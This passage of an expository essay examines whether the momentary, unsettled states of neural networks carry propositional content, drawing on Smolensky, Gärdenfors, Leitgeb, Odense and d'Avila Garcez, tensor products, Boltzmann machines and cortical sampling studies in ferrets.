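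Smolensky uses the same idea to explain expertise. A beginner's network can solve only part of the circuit problem in one cooling, so the beginner needs several and is conscious of a series of steps. An expert's network solves the whole problem in one cooling, and the expert perceives the answer in a single conscious step. Smolensky had not tested this account with simulations, but he expected careful experiments to reveal the hidden order within the expert's single step.

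Smolensky assumes that a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds for each update, so 500 updates take about five seconds. A single settling that long fits awkwardly with the proposal of Rumelhart and colleagues, who expected processes longer than about half a second to have a serial component. Five seconds is also long enough for a person to notice intermediate results.

In an idealised network with two possible answers, Smolensky directly assigns a content to unfinished states. He treats "the answer is A" as a proposition and defines its degree of truth as the average value of the nodes that represent the answer, from −1 for false to 1 for true. Here, the harmony of any state follows exactly from that average and the average activity of the rules on each side. He expects such summaries to be much less exact in realistic networks, where rules overlap in more complicated ways.

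Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, generalizes this into a hypothesis about intuitive thought. He distinguishes a conceptual level of description, which uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, from a subconceptual level, which describes the activity of individual units. He proposes that a complete, formal and precise account is generally possible only at the subconceptual level, and that conceptual descriptions approximate it as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. In the circuit network, macrodecisions are therefore "approximately like the firing of production rules".

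The approximation fails when conditions are not ideal. If nobody specifies what happened to R₁, the four-rule production system stops at once, because none of its rules has its condition met. The network still settles on one of the answers that fit the available facts. If the given facts contradict one another, the network tends towards an answer that breaks the fewest laws possible, whereas in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

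Smolensky allows for more literal sequences of inference when people consciously follow rules. A person recalls one verbal rule at a time, and the pattern of activity representing it has to stay stable while the person applies it. Smolensky thinks a conceptual description fits this kind of thinking well but fits intuition only crudely.

The circuit network is an imperfect example of his hypothesis. He holds that single units in the intuitive system do not stand for everyday concepts, but the nodes in this network stand for changes in current, voltage and resistance. An exact account of each update can therefore use circuit terms. Only the description of the run as a chain of whole inferences is approximate.

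### Whether the network merely implements a serial reasoner

If the network's macrodecisions follow the production system's order, a critic can argue that the network just implements a serial reasoner, as a computer's circuits implement a program. On this view, the fluctuating nodes are hardware, and the four conclusions are real steps in the program the nodes run.

Smolensky replies that a network counts as a mere implementation of a program only if the program describes the network's behaviour exactly and completely at the conceptual level. A computer running an ordinary program meets this condition, since anyone who knows the program can predict its results without thinking about the computer's circuits. The four-rule production system does not meet it for the circuit network. It gives the right answer and the average order, but it cannot predict the two wrong answers in 30 runs or the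 response to contradictory facts. He concedes that finding an exact program at the conceptual level would be a "genuine defeat" for the research programme he is defending.

He also considers the argument that any such network is a symbolic program because an ordinary computer can simulate it. But the symbols in the simulation stand for activations and connection strengths, so the program calculates what the nodes will do and does not reason in the concepts of the task.

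The reply succeeds against the production system in the 1984 paper, but it does not rule out a better one. Riley and Smolensky say that production systems can be programmed to display any behaviour, and claim only that networks achieve some kinds more naturally. A critic could add random choices, partial matching and rules of different strengths until the program also reproduced the errors. Smolensky regards such additions as softening a symbolic system by hand. If they reproduced every update, the program would be the network in another notation and would no longer draw four conclusions in sequence.

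His reply also leaves open whether the network has intermediate conclusions, because an approximate description can still describe something real. If interventions showed that V₁ usually locked before V₂ and determined V₂'s value, we could fairly call "V₁ down" an intermediate conclusion in the runs where this happened, even though no production had fired. But the network would have no conclusion until a variable locked. While total resistance is still flickering, the network's state at each update describes a definite change in every quantity, but none of those descriptions is yet a conclusion.

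## Rules for reading a proposition off a network state

The circuit network's momentary states were easy to describe because its designers had given every pair of nodes a meaning. Some logicians have looked for a more general method, in which they choose an interpretation map for a network's global states and then work out which laws of logic its changes of state obey. With a suitable map, every state has a propositional content by definition. It is not yet clear whether that content helps explain what the network does next.

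### Ordering states by information

*How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information* presents a simple rule, which Gärdenfors developed with Christian Balkenius, for deciding which schemas a network state represents. A schema is a list of minimum activations, one for each unit, and a state represents it when every unit is at least as active as the list requires. In a network of four units, for example, the state (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0) represents the schema (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) but not the schema (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). A schema with higher minimums contains more information, and a state that represents one schema also represents every schema with lower minimums.

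The conjunction of two schemata takes the larger of the two values for each unit, and the disjunction takes the smaller. A value of 0 imposes no requirement, so an inactive unit adds nothing to the content. This is the more sensible of the two ways of treating inactive units in the room network, although here it is part of the definition. Negation is harder to define. Subtracting each value from 1 works like ordinary negation if units can only be on or off, but with graded units the schema (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would be its own negation. Gärdenfors's explanation is that activity carries only positive information, so a low value reflects a lack of evidence for something rather than evidence against it.

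He then defines inference in terms of settling. Hold a schema α in place as a minimum and let the network settle. If the settled state represents β, then β follows from α. In symbols,

α |~ β if and only if [α]^α ≥ β

where [α]^α is the state that the network reaches from α while α stays in place.

In one of his examples, units 1 and 2 are held on, and unit 2 excites unit 3, which comes on. If unit 4 is also held on, it inhibits unit 3 more strongly than unit 2 excites it, so unit 3 stays off. Adding a premise has removed a conclusion, so the inference is what logicians call nonmonotonic or defeasible. Such inferences are common in everyday reasoning. For example, people infer that a bird can fly and drop the conclusion when they learn that it is a penguin.

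Defeasible inference still has laws, such as cumulativity, which means that adding a conclusion to the premises leaves the other conclusions unchanged. Gärdenfors thinks cumulativity holds for almost all networks with a well-defined settled state, but he gives an exception. Features A and B strongly excite each other, A also excites C, B also excites D, and C and D inhibit each other. If A becomes active before B, C becomes active before D and suppresses it. The reverse happens if B becomes active first. A and B therefore follow from each other but have different consequences. In simulations with a more biologically realistic rule for adding up inputs, cumulativity held in every network tested.

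Another familiar law, that γ follows from "α or β" if it follows from α and also from β, fails more often. The network's version of "α or β" contains only the activity that the two schemata share. Suppose α is (1, 1, 0, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1, 0). They share only unit 2, and if unit 2 by itself inhibits the unit for γ, then γ no longer follows. A state with only unit 2 on therefore doesn't represent the thought that one of two things is true. This limits how the map can be used to interpret a half-settled network in which alternatives still appear to be open.

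All these laws connect a starting schema with a settled state, and none covers the steps between. Gärdenfors compares the activity of the units to the motion of gas molecules, and inference to a slower property such as temperature. He thinks it is "a kind of category error" to speak of inferences at the level of the units.

### Birds, penguins and transient beliefs

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb adds a formal language and proves which laws hold for which networks. The nodes in his nets are either on or off, and all update together. Some connections excite a node, while others block an excitatory connection. A node is on if the input holds it on, or if an active node excites it through a connection that nothing is blocking. An interpretation map assigns a set of nodes to each sentence. Leitgeb defines the net as believing a sentence in a given state if all the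 nodes in that set are on. The definition applies to every state, whether or not the net has settled.

His example has four nodes plus a bias node that is always on. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. "Bird" corresponds to node 1, "can fly" to nodes 1 and 2, "has wings" to nodes 1 and 3, and "penguin" to nodes 1 and 4. "And" combines two sets of nodes, and "not" takes the nodes outside a set. Under these rules, the map allows only four situations, and each node rules out one of them.

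| Node | Situation it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 | There is no bird |
| 2 | A penguin with wings that cannot fly |
| 3 | A penguin without wings that can fly |
| 4 | A bird with wings that can fly and is not a penguin |

The proposition assigned to a state is then the set of situations compatible with its active nodes. With only node 1 on, the content is that there is a bird, and three situations remain. After one update, nodes 2 and 3 are also on, and the content is that there is a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin. If the input is nodes 1 and 4, only node 3 comes on, and the content changes from "a penguin" to "a winged penguin that cannot fly". The "cannot fly" part comes from the map, which contains no situation with a winged penguin that can fly.

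Leitgeb's laws come from *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990), which describes five systems of increasingly demanding rules, though not every system includes all the rules of the one before. The weakest, system C, consists of cumulativity and a few basic rules, such as that every sentence follows from itself. System CL adds a rule about circles: if b follows from a, c from b, and a from c, then all three have the same consequences. Leitgeb shows that every net without loops obeys CL's rules, and that for every set of conditionals obeying those rules, there is a net without loops that realizes it. If such a net also has no blocking connections, its inferences are monotonic, so extra premises never remove a conclusion.

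For these results to hold, the map must match a tautology with the bias node alone, a contradiction with all the nodes, and a conjunction with the combined nodes of its parts. If one sentence implies another, the first sentence's nodes must include all of the second's. The net must also reach the same stable state from every starting point when its input is the pattern for a sentence. The cube network fails this last condition, because the same drawing can lead it to either of two cubes. Nets without loops always meet it, but a constraint-satisfying network consists largely of loops.

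Leitgeb describes a run as a single inference from the input to the stable state. The states in between also have contents, but his laws do not make those contents conclusions. Suppose that in a net of three nodes, "ostrich" excites both "flies" and "heavy", and "heavy" blocks the connection from "ostrich" to "flies". With "ostrich" held on, the other two nodes come on at the first update. At the second, "flies" goes off, and the net is stable. Between these updates, the net believes, by Leitgeb's definition, that the ostrich flies. Adding "flies" to the input makes the net settle in a different state, with all three nodes on. Cumulativity guarantees only that beliefs in the final state could have been added to the premises without changing the result, not beliefs that appear and disappear on the way.

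A passing belief can still be a real step in some nets. If node 1 excites node 2 and node 2 excites node 3, with no connections back, then node 3 depends on node 2 and not the reverse. The evidence about the circuit network does not show this kind of one-way dependence. Here the dependence comes from the absence of feedback, not from the laws of system C.

In *Interpreted Dynamical Systems and Qualitative Laws*, Leitgeb extends the approach to any system whose states have been assigned sentences, including artificial neural networks, logic programs and evolutionary systems. The evolutionary case makes it hard to treat the laws as a sign of reasoning, because an evolving population can satisfy the rules of a defeasible logic without anyone supposing that it draws conclusions.

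### A network that never settles

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) includes networks that end in a repeating cycle. It maps each network state to the set of truth assignments that fit that state. An aggregation function then combines the sets for the states that the network keeps returning to. If the combined set contains only assignments that make a given set of sentences true, the network is a model of those sentences. If the combined set also determines everything that follows from them, the network encodes them.

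Their simplest example has two units, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other. A unit comes on if its net input is at least 0, and both units update together.

| State (A, B) | Net input to A | Net input to B | Next state | Content at that instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | Neither A nor B |
| (1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | (1, 1) | A but not B |
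| (0, 1) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 1) | B but not A |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | (0, 0) | Both A and B |

From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (0, 0), which represents that neither A nor B is true, and (1, 1), which represents that both are. The aggregation function takes the union of these two contents, so the network's content over time is "A if and only if B", which is weaker than its content at any moment of the cycle. A person who alternately asserted "both" and "neither" would seem to keep changing their mind rather than to be asserting "A if and only if B".

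The result here depends heavily on the choice of aggregation function. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use the intersection of the contents in some of their other examples. Here the intersection would be empty because no truth assignment fits both states, and they interpret an empty result as a network with no beliefs. Leitgeb describes a net that can alternate in the same way, with two nodes both on and then both off, and he assigns it no conclusion for that input. Three reasonable treatments of alternation therefore give a biconditional, no beliefs and no conclusion.

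Even with the same weights and map, the content over time also depends on the timing of the updates. If A and B are updated alternately, the network leaves (0, 0) at the first update and never returns. It keeps visiting (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose union is "A or B". The room, cube and circuit simulations all updated one unit at a time.

The state (1, 0) shows most clearly how content at an instant can differ from content over time. Its content, "A but not B", is incompatible with the biconditional that the network encodes. But no state leads to (1, 0) when the units update together, so it occurs only if someone starts the network there. In another of the paper's examples, the network reaches such a state without being started in it. This network encodes the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B", using a unit for each of the three sentences and a hidden unit between the inputs and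 C. Started with B and C on, it moves to a state with A on and C off, and one update later C comes on. The middle state represents A as true and C as false, which violates the rule "C if A". The network has to pass through this state because activity takes two updates to get from A to C.

The framework can remove this awkward state by changing what counts as a moment. Its "computation time" is the number of updates that make up one step of the interpretation. If that number is 2, the run goes straight from "B and C" to "A and C". In a ring of three units that pass their activity round, every state returns to itself after three updates, so with a computation time of 3 the network counts as never changing. Someone building a network to carry out a logic program can reasonably choose the computation time as part of the design. For a network that nobody designed, or for a brain, one would need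 a reason to think that some instants have a content and the ones between them have none.

In *Toward a Logic for Neural Networks*, Hornischer (2019) applies logic to whole trajectories rather than to instants. He treats two runs as the same behaviour if they join the same path and, before joining, have visited the same stable states and gone round the same cycles. The other states they pass through before joining may differ. He follows a rule of thumb from dynamical systems theory that the information a system computes is in its stable states and cycles. This is useful for describing what a network computes, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether transient states have propositional content.

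*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, a follow-up by d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), applies the same framework to several ways of linking logic and networks. A designer can set the weights to fit a set of sentences, or training can penalize outputs that violate them. In other cases, a whole class of networks is equivalent to a logic. For example, Hopfield networks are equivalent to penalty logic, in which each sentence has a weight and an assignment's penalty is the total weight of the sentences it makes false.

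Suppose the sentences are "A or B" with weight 3, "not A" with weight 1 and "not B" with weight 2. The total penalty is 3 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0), 2 for (0, 1) and 3 for (1, 1). A network with a connection of −3 between the units and biases of 2 on A and 1 on B has these values as its energy, apart from a constant. Each transient state then has a content and a penalty that measures how badly the content fits the constraints. The mixed cube state also becomes an ordinary assignment with a penalty. Like that state, (0, 1) is not the best assignment, but the network can still settle there because changing either unit raises the penalty to 3.

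### What stops a state from meaning anything

These results would show very little if we could choose any map from states to contents. Suppose the only requirement is that states with the same activity in their visible units have the same content. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that a network with a single stable state could then encode any set of sentences, because we could assign that state all the situations in which the sentences are true. They compare this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the states of any physical system can be matched with those of any automaton, so that everything implements every program. Transient states have the same problem. If no state recurs, someone could assign the lines of a proof by Euclid to the first hundred states of a run and claim that the network had proved the theorem.

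Limits on the map from states to propositions rule this out. Under the limit that Odense and d'Avila Garcez call neurons-as-atoms, each basic sentence has its own unit, and the same activation means the same truth value in every unit. Assigning sentences to units therefore fixes the content of every network state, including states nobody has observed. The Euclid map fails because it assigns its lines one state at a time.

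The rule still allows more than one reading. In the two-unit network, one could let 0 stand for true and 1 for false in both units. The content over time would still be "A if and only if B", but each instant read as "both" would now read as "neither", and vice versa. Reversing only one unit would turn the biconditional into "exactly one of A and B", which the rule forbids. So in this case the rule fixes the content over time but not the content at an instant. When the units take turns, it doesn't fix the content over time either, since reversing both units changes "A or B" into "not both A and B".

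Neurons-as-atoms also excludes distributed representations and needs a separate unit for every basic sentence. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore allow a looser map in which some units select a sentence and others give its truth value. In one example, two units select one of four objects, and two more show which of two properties it has. Each stable state describes a single object. The network stays with whichever object it starts with, so getting the full set of facts requires four separate runs and combining their stable states.

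Leitgeb's conditions set a different kind of limit. They require the contents to fit together logically and the net to produce suitable results for every sentence in the language, not just along one convenient run. They still don't determine what the contents are about. If we replace "bird", "can fly", "has wings" and "penguin" with "ship", "floats", "has a mast" and "wreck", every law still holds. Deciding between birds and ships requires looking outside the net at what usually causes its inputs or at the data it was trained on. d'Avila Garcez and Odense similarly say that the logic has to fit the dataset, since otherwise every network represents all possible knowledge.

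A systematic map from network states to propositions and a connection to the world answer the objection that any system can mean anything. The room network has both, since its units and weights come from descriptions of real rooms. But the evidence for a map comes mostly from inputs and settled states, where an observer can compare the network with a kitchen or a bird. Extrapolating from these to transient states may be reasonable, but a map that fits every settled state can still be wrong about the states in between.

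### Who loves whom

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and thought it required representations whose parts have a definite arrangement, as in a sentence. A set of active features has no arrangement, so if "John", "loves" and "Mary" are all on, the state is the same whoever loves whom. Such a state therefore cannot express propositions that depend on how their parts are arranged, whether or not the network has settled.

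Gärdenfors replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered only networks in which a single unit stands for a whole expression. His schemata combine freely, so they have a simple kind of structure. But he combines them by taking the larger value for each unit, which gives the same result in either order. Smolensky's tensor products give a simple treatment of asymmetric relations, and Gärdenfors concedes that his own approach does not.

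A tensor product binds a filler, such as John, to a role, such as the one who loves. The network represents each as a list of numbers and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds the corresponding products from all the filler-role pairs and uses one unit for each resulting sum.

- John: (2, 1)
- Mary: (1, 3)
- Lover: (1, 1)
- Loved: (1, −1)

John as lover gives (2, 2, 1, 1), and Mary as loved gives (1, −1, 3, −3). Their sum, (3, 1, 4, −2), represents "John loves Mary". The same method gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Mary loves John". Adding the patterns for John and Mary without their roles would give (3, 4) for both propositions.

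Another part of the network can recover who plays each role. To find the lover in (3, 1, 4, −2), it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover pattern, entry by entry, and adds the products. The first pair gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 − 2 = 2. It then divides both results by 2, the sum of the squares in the lover pattern, to get (2, 1), which is John. The same steps with the loved pattern give (1, 3), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role patterns are at right angles, and it would be only approximate if they overlapped.

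So a single state can have a structured proposition as its content, with all its parts present at once. The content of states between two propositions is less clear. The state halfway between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" is (3, 0, 4, 0). Under this map, its lover is (1.5, 2), which is neither John nor Mary. Choosing the nearest known pattern doesn't identify the lover either, because (1.5, 2) is equally far from both. A network changing smoothly from one proposition to the other would pass through states to which the map assigns no definite lover.

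### Whether the parts of a pattern do anything

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products have the wrong kind of parts. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have effects there. In the state (3, 1, 4, −2), no group of units has the pattern for John as lover. The state is a sum that can be divided in many ways. With the role patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same state would bind the filler (3, 4) to the first role and (1, −2) to the second. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts cannot explain what happens next, because "what is merely imaginary can't make things happen".

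Gärdenfors finds this idea of causation odd. When a pocket calculator multiplies 123 by 45 and displays 5535, the electronics cause the result, even though they are not among the displayed symbols. For Smolensky, the parts of a pattern explain its changes only approximately, as macrodecisions do in the circuit network.

An experiment could make the disagreement more precise by taking the state for "John loves Mary", subtracting the pattern for John as lover, adding the pattern for Sue as lover, and observing the rest of the network. If the network then outputs "Sue" for the query "Who loves Mary?", and the same substitution works for other names, that part of the state helps cause the answer, even if it has no group of units to itself. If the network's behaviour changes in some unrelated way, the division into roles and fillers exists only in the map from states to propositions. The outcome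 depends on whether the network has connections that use the role patterns, and the tensor product alone cannot supply those connections.

In his reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, Gärdenfors says that only the lower-level processes have causal power, and that the symbolic structures emerging from them have none. If so, no state arises because of the content of an earlier one, and his networks fail the test that separates inferring from merely thinking of one thing after another. He seems willing to accept this, saying that his notion of inference fits the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's description of associations that "mimic inference, concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'".

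## Networks whose momentary states are samples

Gärdenfors and Leitgeb looked for a network's conclusions in the state it settles into. In *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) proposed a model of perception, now known as the Boltzmann machine, that never settles into a single state. Its units keep switching between true and false while the input lasts. The circuit network also made random choices, but its temperature fell as it ran so that it would find a single best answer. A Boltzmann machine at a fixed temperature visits each interpretation of the input in proportion to its probability. Each of its momentary states is then a sample from a probability distribution.

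Earlier methods represented each hypothesis's probability as a number. In a Boltzmann machine, the unit for a hypothesis with a probability of two thirds is on two thirds of the time.

### A bump or a hollow

A picture of a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. A network can represent the possibilities with two units. One unit is on for light from above and off for light from below, and the other is on for a bump and off for a hollow. Suppose that, given the picture, the light comes from above with probability 0.8, and that the disc is a bump with probability 0.9 if the light comes from above and 0.1 if it comes from below.

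| Light unit | Bump unit | Interpretation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bump lit from above | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 | Hollow lit from below | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | Hollow lit from above | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | Bump lit from below | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The network visits the four states in these proportions if the weight between the units is ln[(0.72 × 0.18)/(0.08 × 0.02)] = ln 81, or about 4.4. Hinton and Sejnowski derive this formula from Bayes' theorem, and Rumelhart and colleagues used it for the room network. The biases are ln(0.08/0.18), about −0.8, for the light unit and ln(0.02/0.18), about −2.2, for the bump unit.

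The units switch by the same random rule as the circuit network's nodes, but with the temperature fixed at 1. *Boltzmann Machines* gives the probability that a unit with net input z turns on as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the light unit is on, the bump unit's input is about 4.4 − 2.2 = 2.2, so it turns on with probability 0.9. If the light unit is off, the input is −2.2 and the probability is 0.1.

At every instant, this network has a definite and complete interpretation of the disc, with no half-active units to explain. But the state (1, 1) is the same whether its probability is 0.72 or 0.99, so the state doesn't indicate confidence. An observer would have to estimate the probability by watching the network over time. Even with 100 independent samples, an estimate of 0.72 would typically be off by four or five percentage points, and successive states of the network are not independent. Hinton and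 Sejnowski note that another unit would need a large fraction of a second to tell whether a unit was on 100 times a second or only 90.

The other units don't need this information, however. A unit that copies another's state is on with the same probability, although neither unit could output the value of that probability.

Sampling also preserves information about which hypotheses go together. The light unit is on 80 per cent of the time and the bump unit 74 per cent. Multiplying these averages as if the units were independent would give a probability of 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.21 for a hollow lit from above, but the actual probability is 0.08. Hinton and Sejnowski make the same point about the Necker cube, for which a Boltzmann machine flips between two whole sets of corner labels.

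The network represents a bump lit from below about 2 per cent of the time. This is not an error, because that interpretation has a probability of 2 per cent, so it would be wrong to say that the network believes its momentary content. "Considering" is a better word, though it still suggests a thinker who holds the options in view, and the network represents only one at a time.

All this assumes that the network has reached equilibrium, where the proportions no longer depend on how it started. Hinton and Sejnowski stress that the computation happens as the network approaches equilibrium. Suppose many copies of the disc network start with both units off, and in each round every copy updates its light unit and then its bump unit. The share of copies that represent a bump lit from above is 28 per cent after one round, 48 per cent after two and 65 per cent after four. Each copy has a definite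 interpretation throughout, but the figure of 28 per cent describes only the collection. When a single brain perceives a single scene, there is no such collection to observe.

### The same spikes under two codes

In 2006 the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and colleagues described a different way for neurons to represent probabilities, called the probabilistic population code. In this scheme, the activity of a group of neurons over a short period encodes a whole distribution.

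Suppose that one neuron fires on average twice as often for a bump as for a hollow, and a second fires twice as often for a hollow. Their spikes vary randomly around these averages, following the Poisson distribution, and the expected total is the same for both shapes. If the first neuron fires r₁ spikes and the second fires r₂, then

P(spikes | bump) / P(spikes | hollow) = 2^(r₁ − r₂)

This ratio compares likelihoods, which measure how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Multiplying it by the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) gives the posterior odds (the odds after it). In a simple sampling code, by contrast, a spike from the first neuron might just mean "bump" and a spike from the second "hollow".

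| Spikes (first, second neuron) | Content under the sampling code | Content under the population code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Bump | Evidence favours a bump by 2 to 1 |
| 3, 0 | Bump | Evidence favours a bump by 8 to 1 |
| 0, 1 | Hollow | Evidence favours a hollow by 2 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | Both a bump and a hollow | Evidence favours neither |

In the last row, the state is a contradiction under one code and a sensible report of balanced evidence under the other. The codes also express confidence differently. In the population code, three spikes express more confidence than one, whereas in the sampling code, confidence shows only in how often "bump" recurs. Both codes systematically assign a content to every state, so the limits on interpretation maps discussed earlier do not decide between them. We could decide by examining how the states vary with the evidence, or how the rest of the brain uses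 them.

The population code's contents are also harder to classify. The state might represent that the evidence favours a bump by 2 to 1, which is a proposition that can be false. But a brain that uses this code need not represent evidence or odds, so the state might instead be a graded attitude to two simpler propositions, that the disc is a bump and that it is a hollow.

### Ferrets in the dark

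Neurons in the visual cortex fire differently each time an animal sees the same image, and they fire even in complete darkness. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains how sampling would account for both. When an image is present, the activity consists of samples from the posterior distribution. When there is no image, the posterior reduces to the prior, so the activity reflects what the animal expects to see in general.

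This predicts that cortical activity in darkness should match activity during natural vision, averaged over many scenes. Suppose that half of the images an animal sees make a bump 90 per cent probable and the other half make it 50 per cent probable. If these probabilities are accurate, 70 per cent of the objects are bumps, and the cortex should represent a bump 70 per cent of the time in the dark. The match between activity in darkness and activity during vision should improve as the animal's internal model becomes more accurate.

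Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model*, tested this prediction in ferrets. An abstract of the project, *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, describes recordings from 14 awake animals aged 29 to 151 days, made with a row of 16 electrodes. The ferrets either watched a movie or sat in complete darkness. The researchers divided the recordings into bins of 2 milliseconds and marked each electrode as active or inactive in each bin, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns. They then measured how much the frequencies of these patterns differed between the two conditions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

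D(P‖Q) = Σ P(pattern) ln[P(pattern)/Q(pattern)]

The divergence is zero if each pattern is as common in one condition as in the other. After visual development, it was less than 1.5 per cent of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the patterns. *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* reports that the similarity between activity in darkness and responses to movies of natural scenes increased with age. Activity in darkness resembled these responses more than it resembled responses to artificial images such as moving gratings.

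These results concern the frequencies of thousands of patterns. Nobody worked out what any single pattern represented, so even a perfect match would leave the interpretation map unknown.

Okun, Yger and colleagues (2012), in *Population Rate Dynamics and Multineuron Firing Patterns in Sensory Cortex*, offered a simpler explanation. Cortical neurons tend to become more and less active together, and these swings in overall activity could make the two sets of patterns look alike. To test this, they scrambled their own recordings from rats and cats, preserving each neuron's average rate and the swings in total activity but randomizing everything else. The divergence between two scrambled recordings was close to the divergence between the originals.

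*How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues, 2013) is a reply from the group that did the ferret study. If two original recordings match in every respect, their scrambled versions must match too, so comparing scrambled versions with each other proves little. When Fiser and colleagues compared real movie activity with scrambled activity from darkness, the divergence did not fall significantly with age, and it stayed above the baseline in adults. So the match in the ferrets involves more than swings in overall activity.

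Okun, Yger and Harris (2013), in a response also titled *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations*, accepted this but denied that it showed a learned model of the world. They had simulated a randomly connected network that learned nothing. The divergence between its driven and spontaneous activity rose from 45 to 74 bits per second when they scrambled the spontaneous activity, so the two had detailed patterns in common. They shared these patterns simply because the same connections produced both kinds of activity.

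Fiser and colleagues replied that Okun and colleagues had not shown that a random network would also match natural scenes better than noise or gratings. This is a fair reply, because random wiring doesn't obviously explain the specific match to natural scenes in the ferret result. In ferrets whose eyelids had been sutured shut, spontaneous and evoked activity still became more alike with age, although Fiser and colleagues found that visual experience mattered in the oldest group. The cortex may be adapted to natural scenes partly through development rather than learning, a possibility the 2011 paper had left open.

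### Attempts to separate the codes

Random-looking activity is not good evidence of random sampling either. Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues reproduced key features of spontaneous activity and trial-to-trial variability in a network with no randomness (*Where's the Noise?*, 2015). The trend in ferrets may also not be general, since Avitan, Pujic and Mölter found the opposite in zebrafish larvae (*Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*).

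Recent modelling has mostly concerned how a network could acquire the right spontaneous activity. Asabuki and Clopath (2025) propose two biologically plausible learning rules for this in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*. Such models show that a brain could learn to replay the statistics of its surroundings, but they do not show that perception uses the replayed states as samples.

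A more direct approach is to find experiments in which the codes predict different results. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) looks for tasks that maximize the difference. It treats the classic population code as a likelihood code and neural sampling as a posterior code. The key difference is then whether a change in the prior alters early sensory responses. An experimenter might show mostly bumps in one session and mostly hollows in another, and compare the responses to the same ambiguous disc. Activity in early visual areas should shift with the session under a posterior code, but not under a likelihood code, because there the prior comes in later.

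Even a clear result would not fully determine what a momentary state means. A population code could encode a posterior distribution instead of a likelihood, and its activity would then also shift with the prior. To show that a state is a sample, researchers would also need to find the cortex jumping between complete interpretations. Averaging over trials hides such jumps, but single-trial recordings of decisions may reveal them.

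### Whether sampling is inference

The title of Hinton and Sejnowski's paper calls perception a kind of inference, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He thought people perceive things by unconsciously inferring the usual causes of their sensations. For example, someone who presses on the outer corner of a closed eye sees a glow near the nose, because the pressed part of the retina normally receives light from that side. They still see the glow there even when they know a finger is causing it.

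Bayes' theorem makes the comparison more exact. Hinton and Sejnowski show that at a temperature of 1, the rule for switching a unit has the same form as the one for updating the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence. When the bump unit responds to the light unit, the frequency with which it comes on equals the probability of a bump given light from above. The light unit's state also affects how often the bump unit is on. Holding the light unit on would raise the share of time the bump unit is on from 74 to 90 per cent, and holding it off would reduce that share to 10 per cent.

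But the influence runs both ways, as it does in the circuit network. Holding the bump unit on raises the light unit's share from 80 to 97 per cent. At equilibrium, the network changes from a bump lit from above to a hollow lit from above as often as it changes back, since 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.08 × 0.9. The same is true of every other pair of states, so nobody could tell from a long recording of the states whether it was running forwards or backwards. Premises and conclusions cannot normally change places like this. If the network infers anything, the inference is most plausibly the whole process that leads from the picture to the right distribution, rather than the steps from one sample to the next.

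In 2017 the philosopher Alex Kiefer argued that processes of this kind are literally inferences. He thinks inference need not be deliberate, since people often draw conclusions without deciding to. He also denies that it requires representations structured like sentences, and thinks such structure alone cannot distinguish inference from association. On his view, unconscious inference can be something a person does, not just something that happens in a part of the brain.

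Boltzmann machine learning gives this view some support. Each weight changes in proportion to how much more often its two units are on together when the environment drives the network than when the network runs freely. If the weights among "oven", "stove" and "refrigerator" made the same evidence count three times, these units would be on together too often in the free-running network, and learning would reduce the weights. A trained connection therefore reflects how things go together in the world, unlike the link between "rain" and "Spain". This answers part of the worry that the network merely associates.

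The philosopher Nico Orlandi argues that Bayesian models of perception do not describe genuine inferences. On her account, the final percept represents the world, but the priors and hypotheses that lead to it do not. They are biases in how the visual system responds, and they work well because the system has adapted to the regularities of natural scenes. A visual system can be built to treat discs that are bright at the top as bumps without containing any statement that light comes from above.

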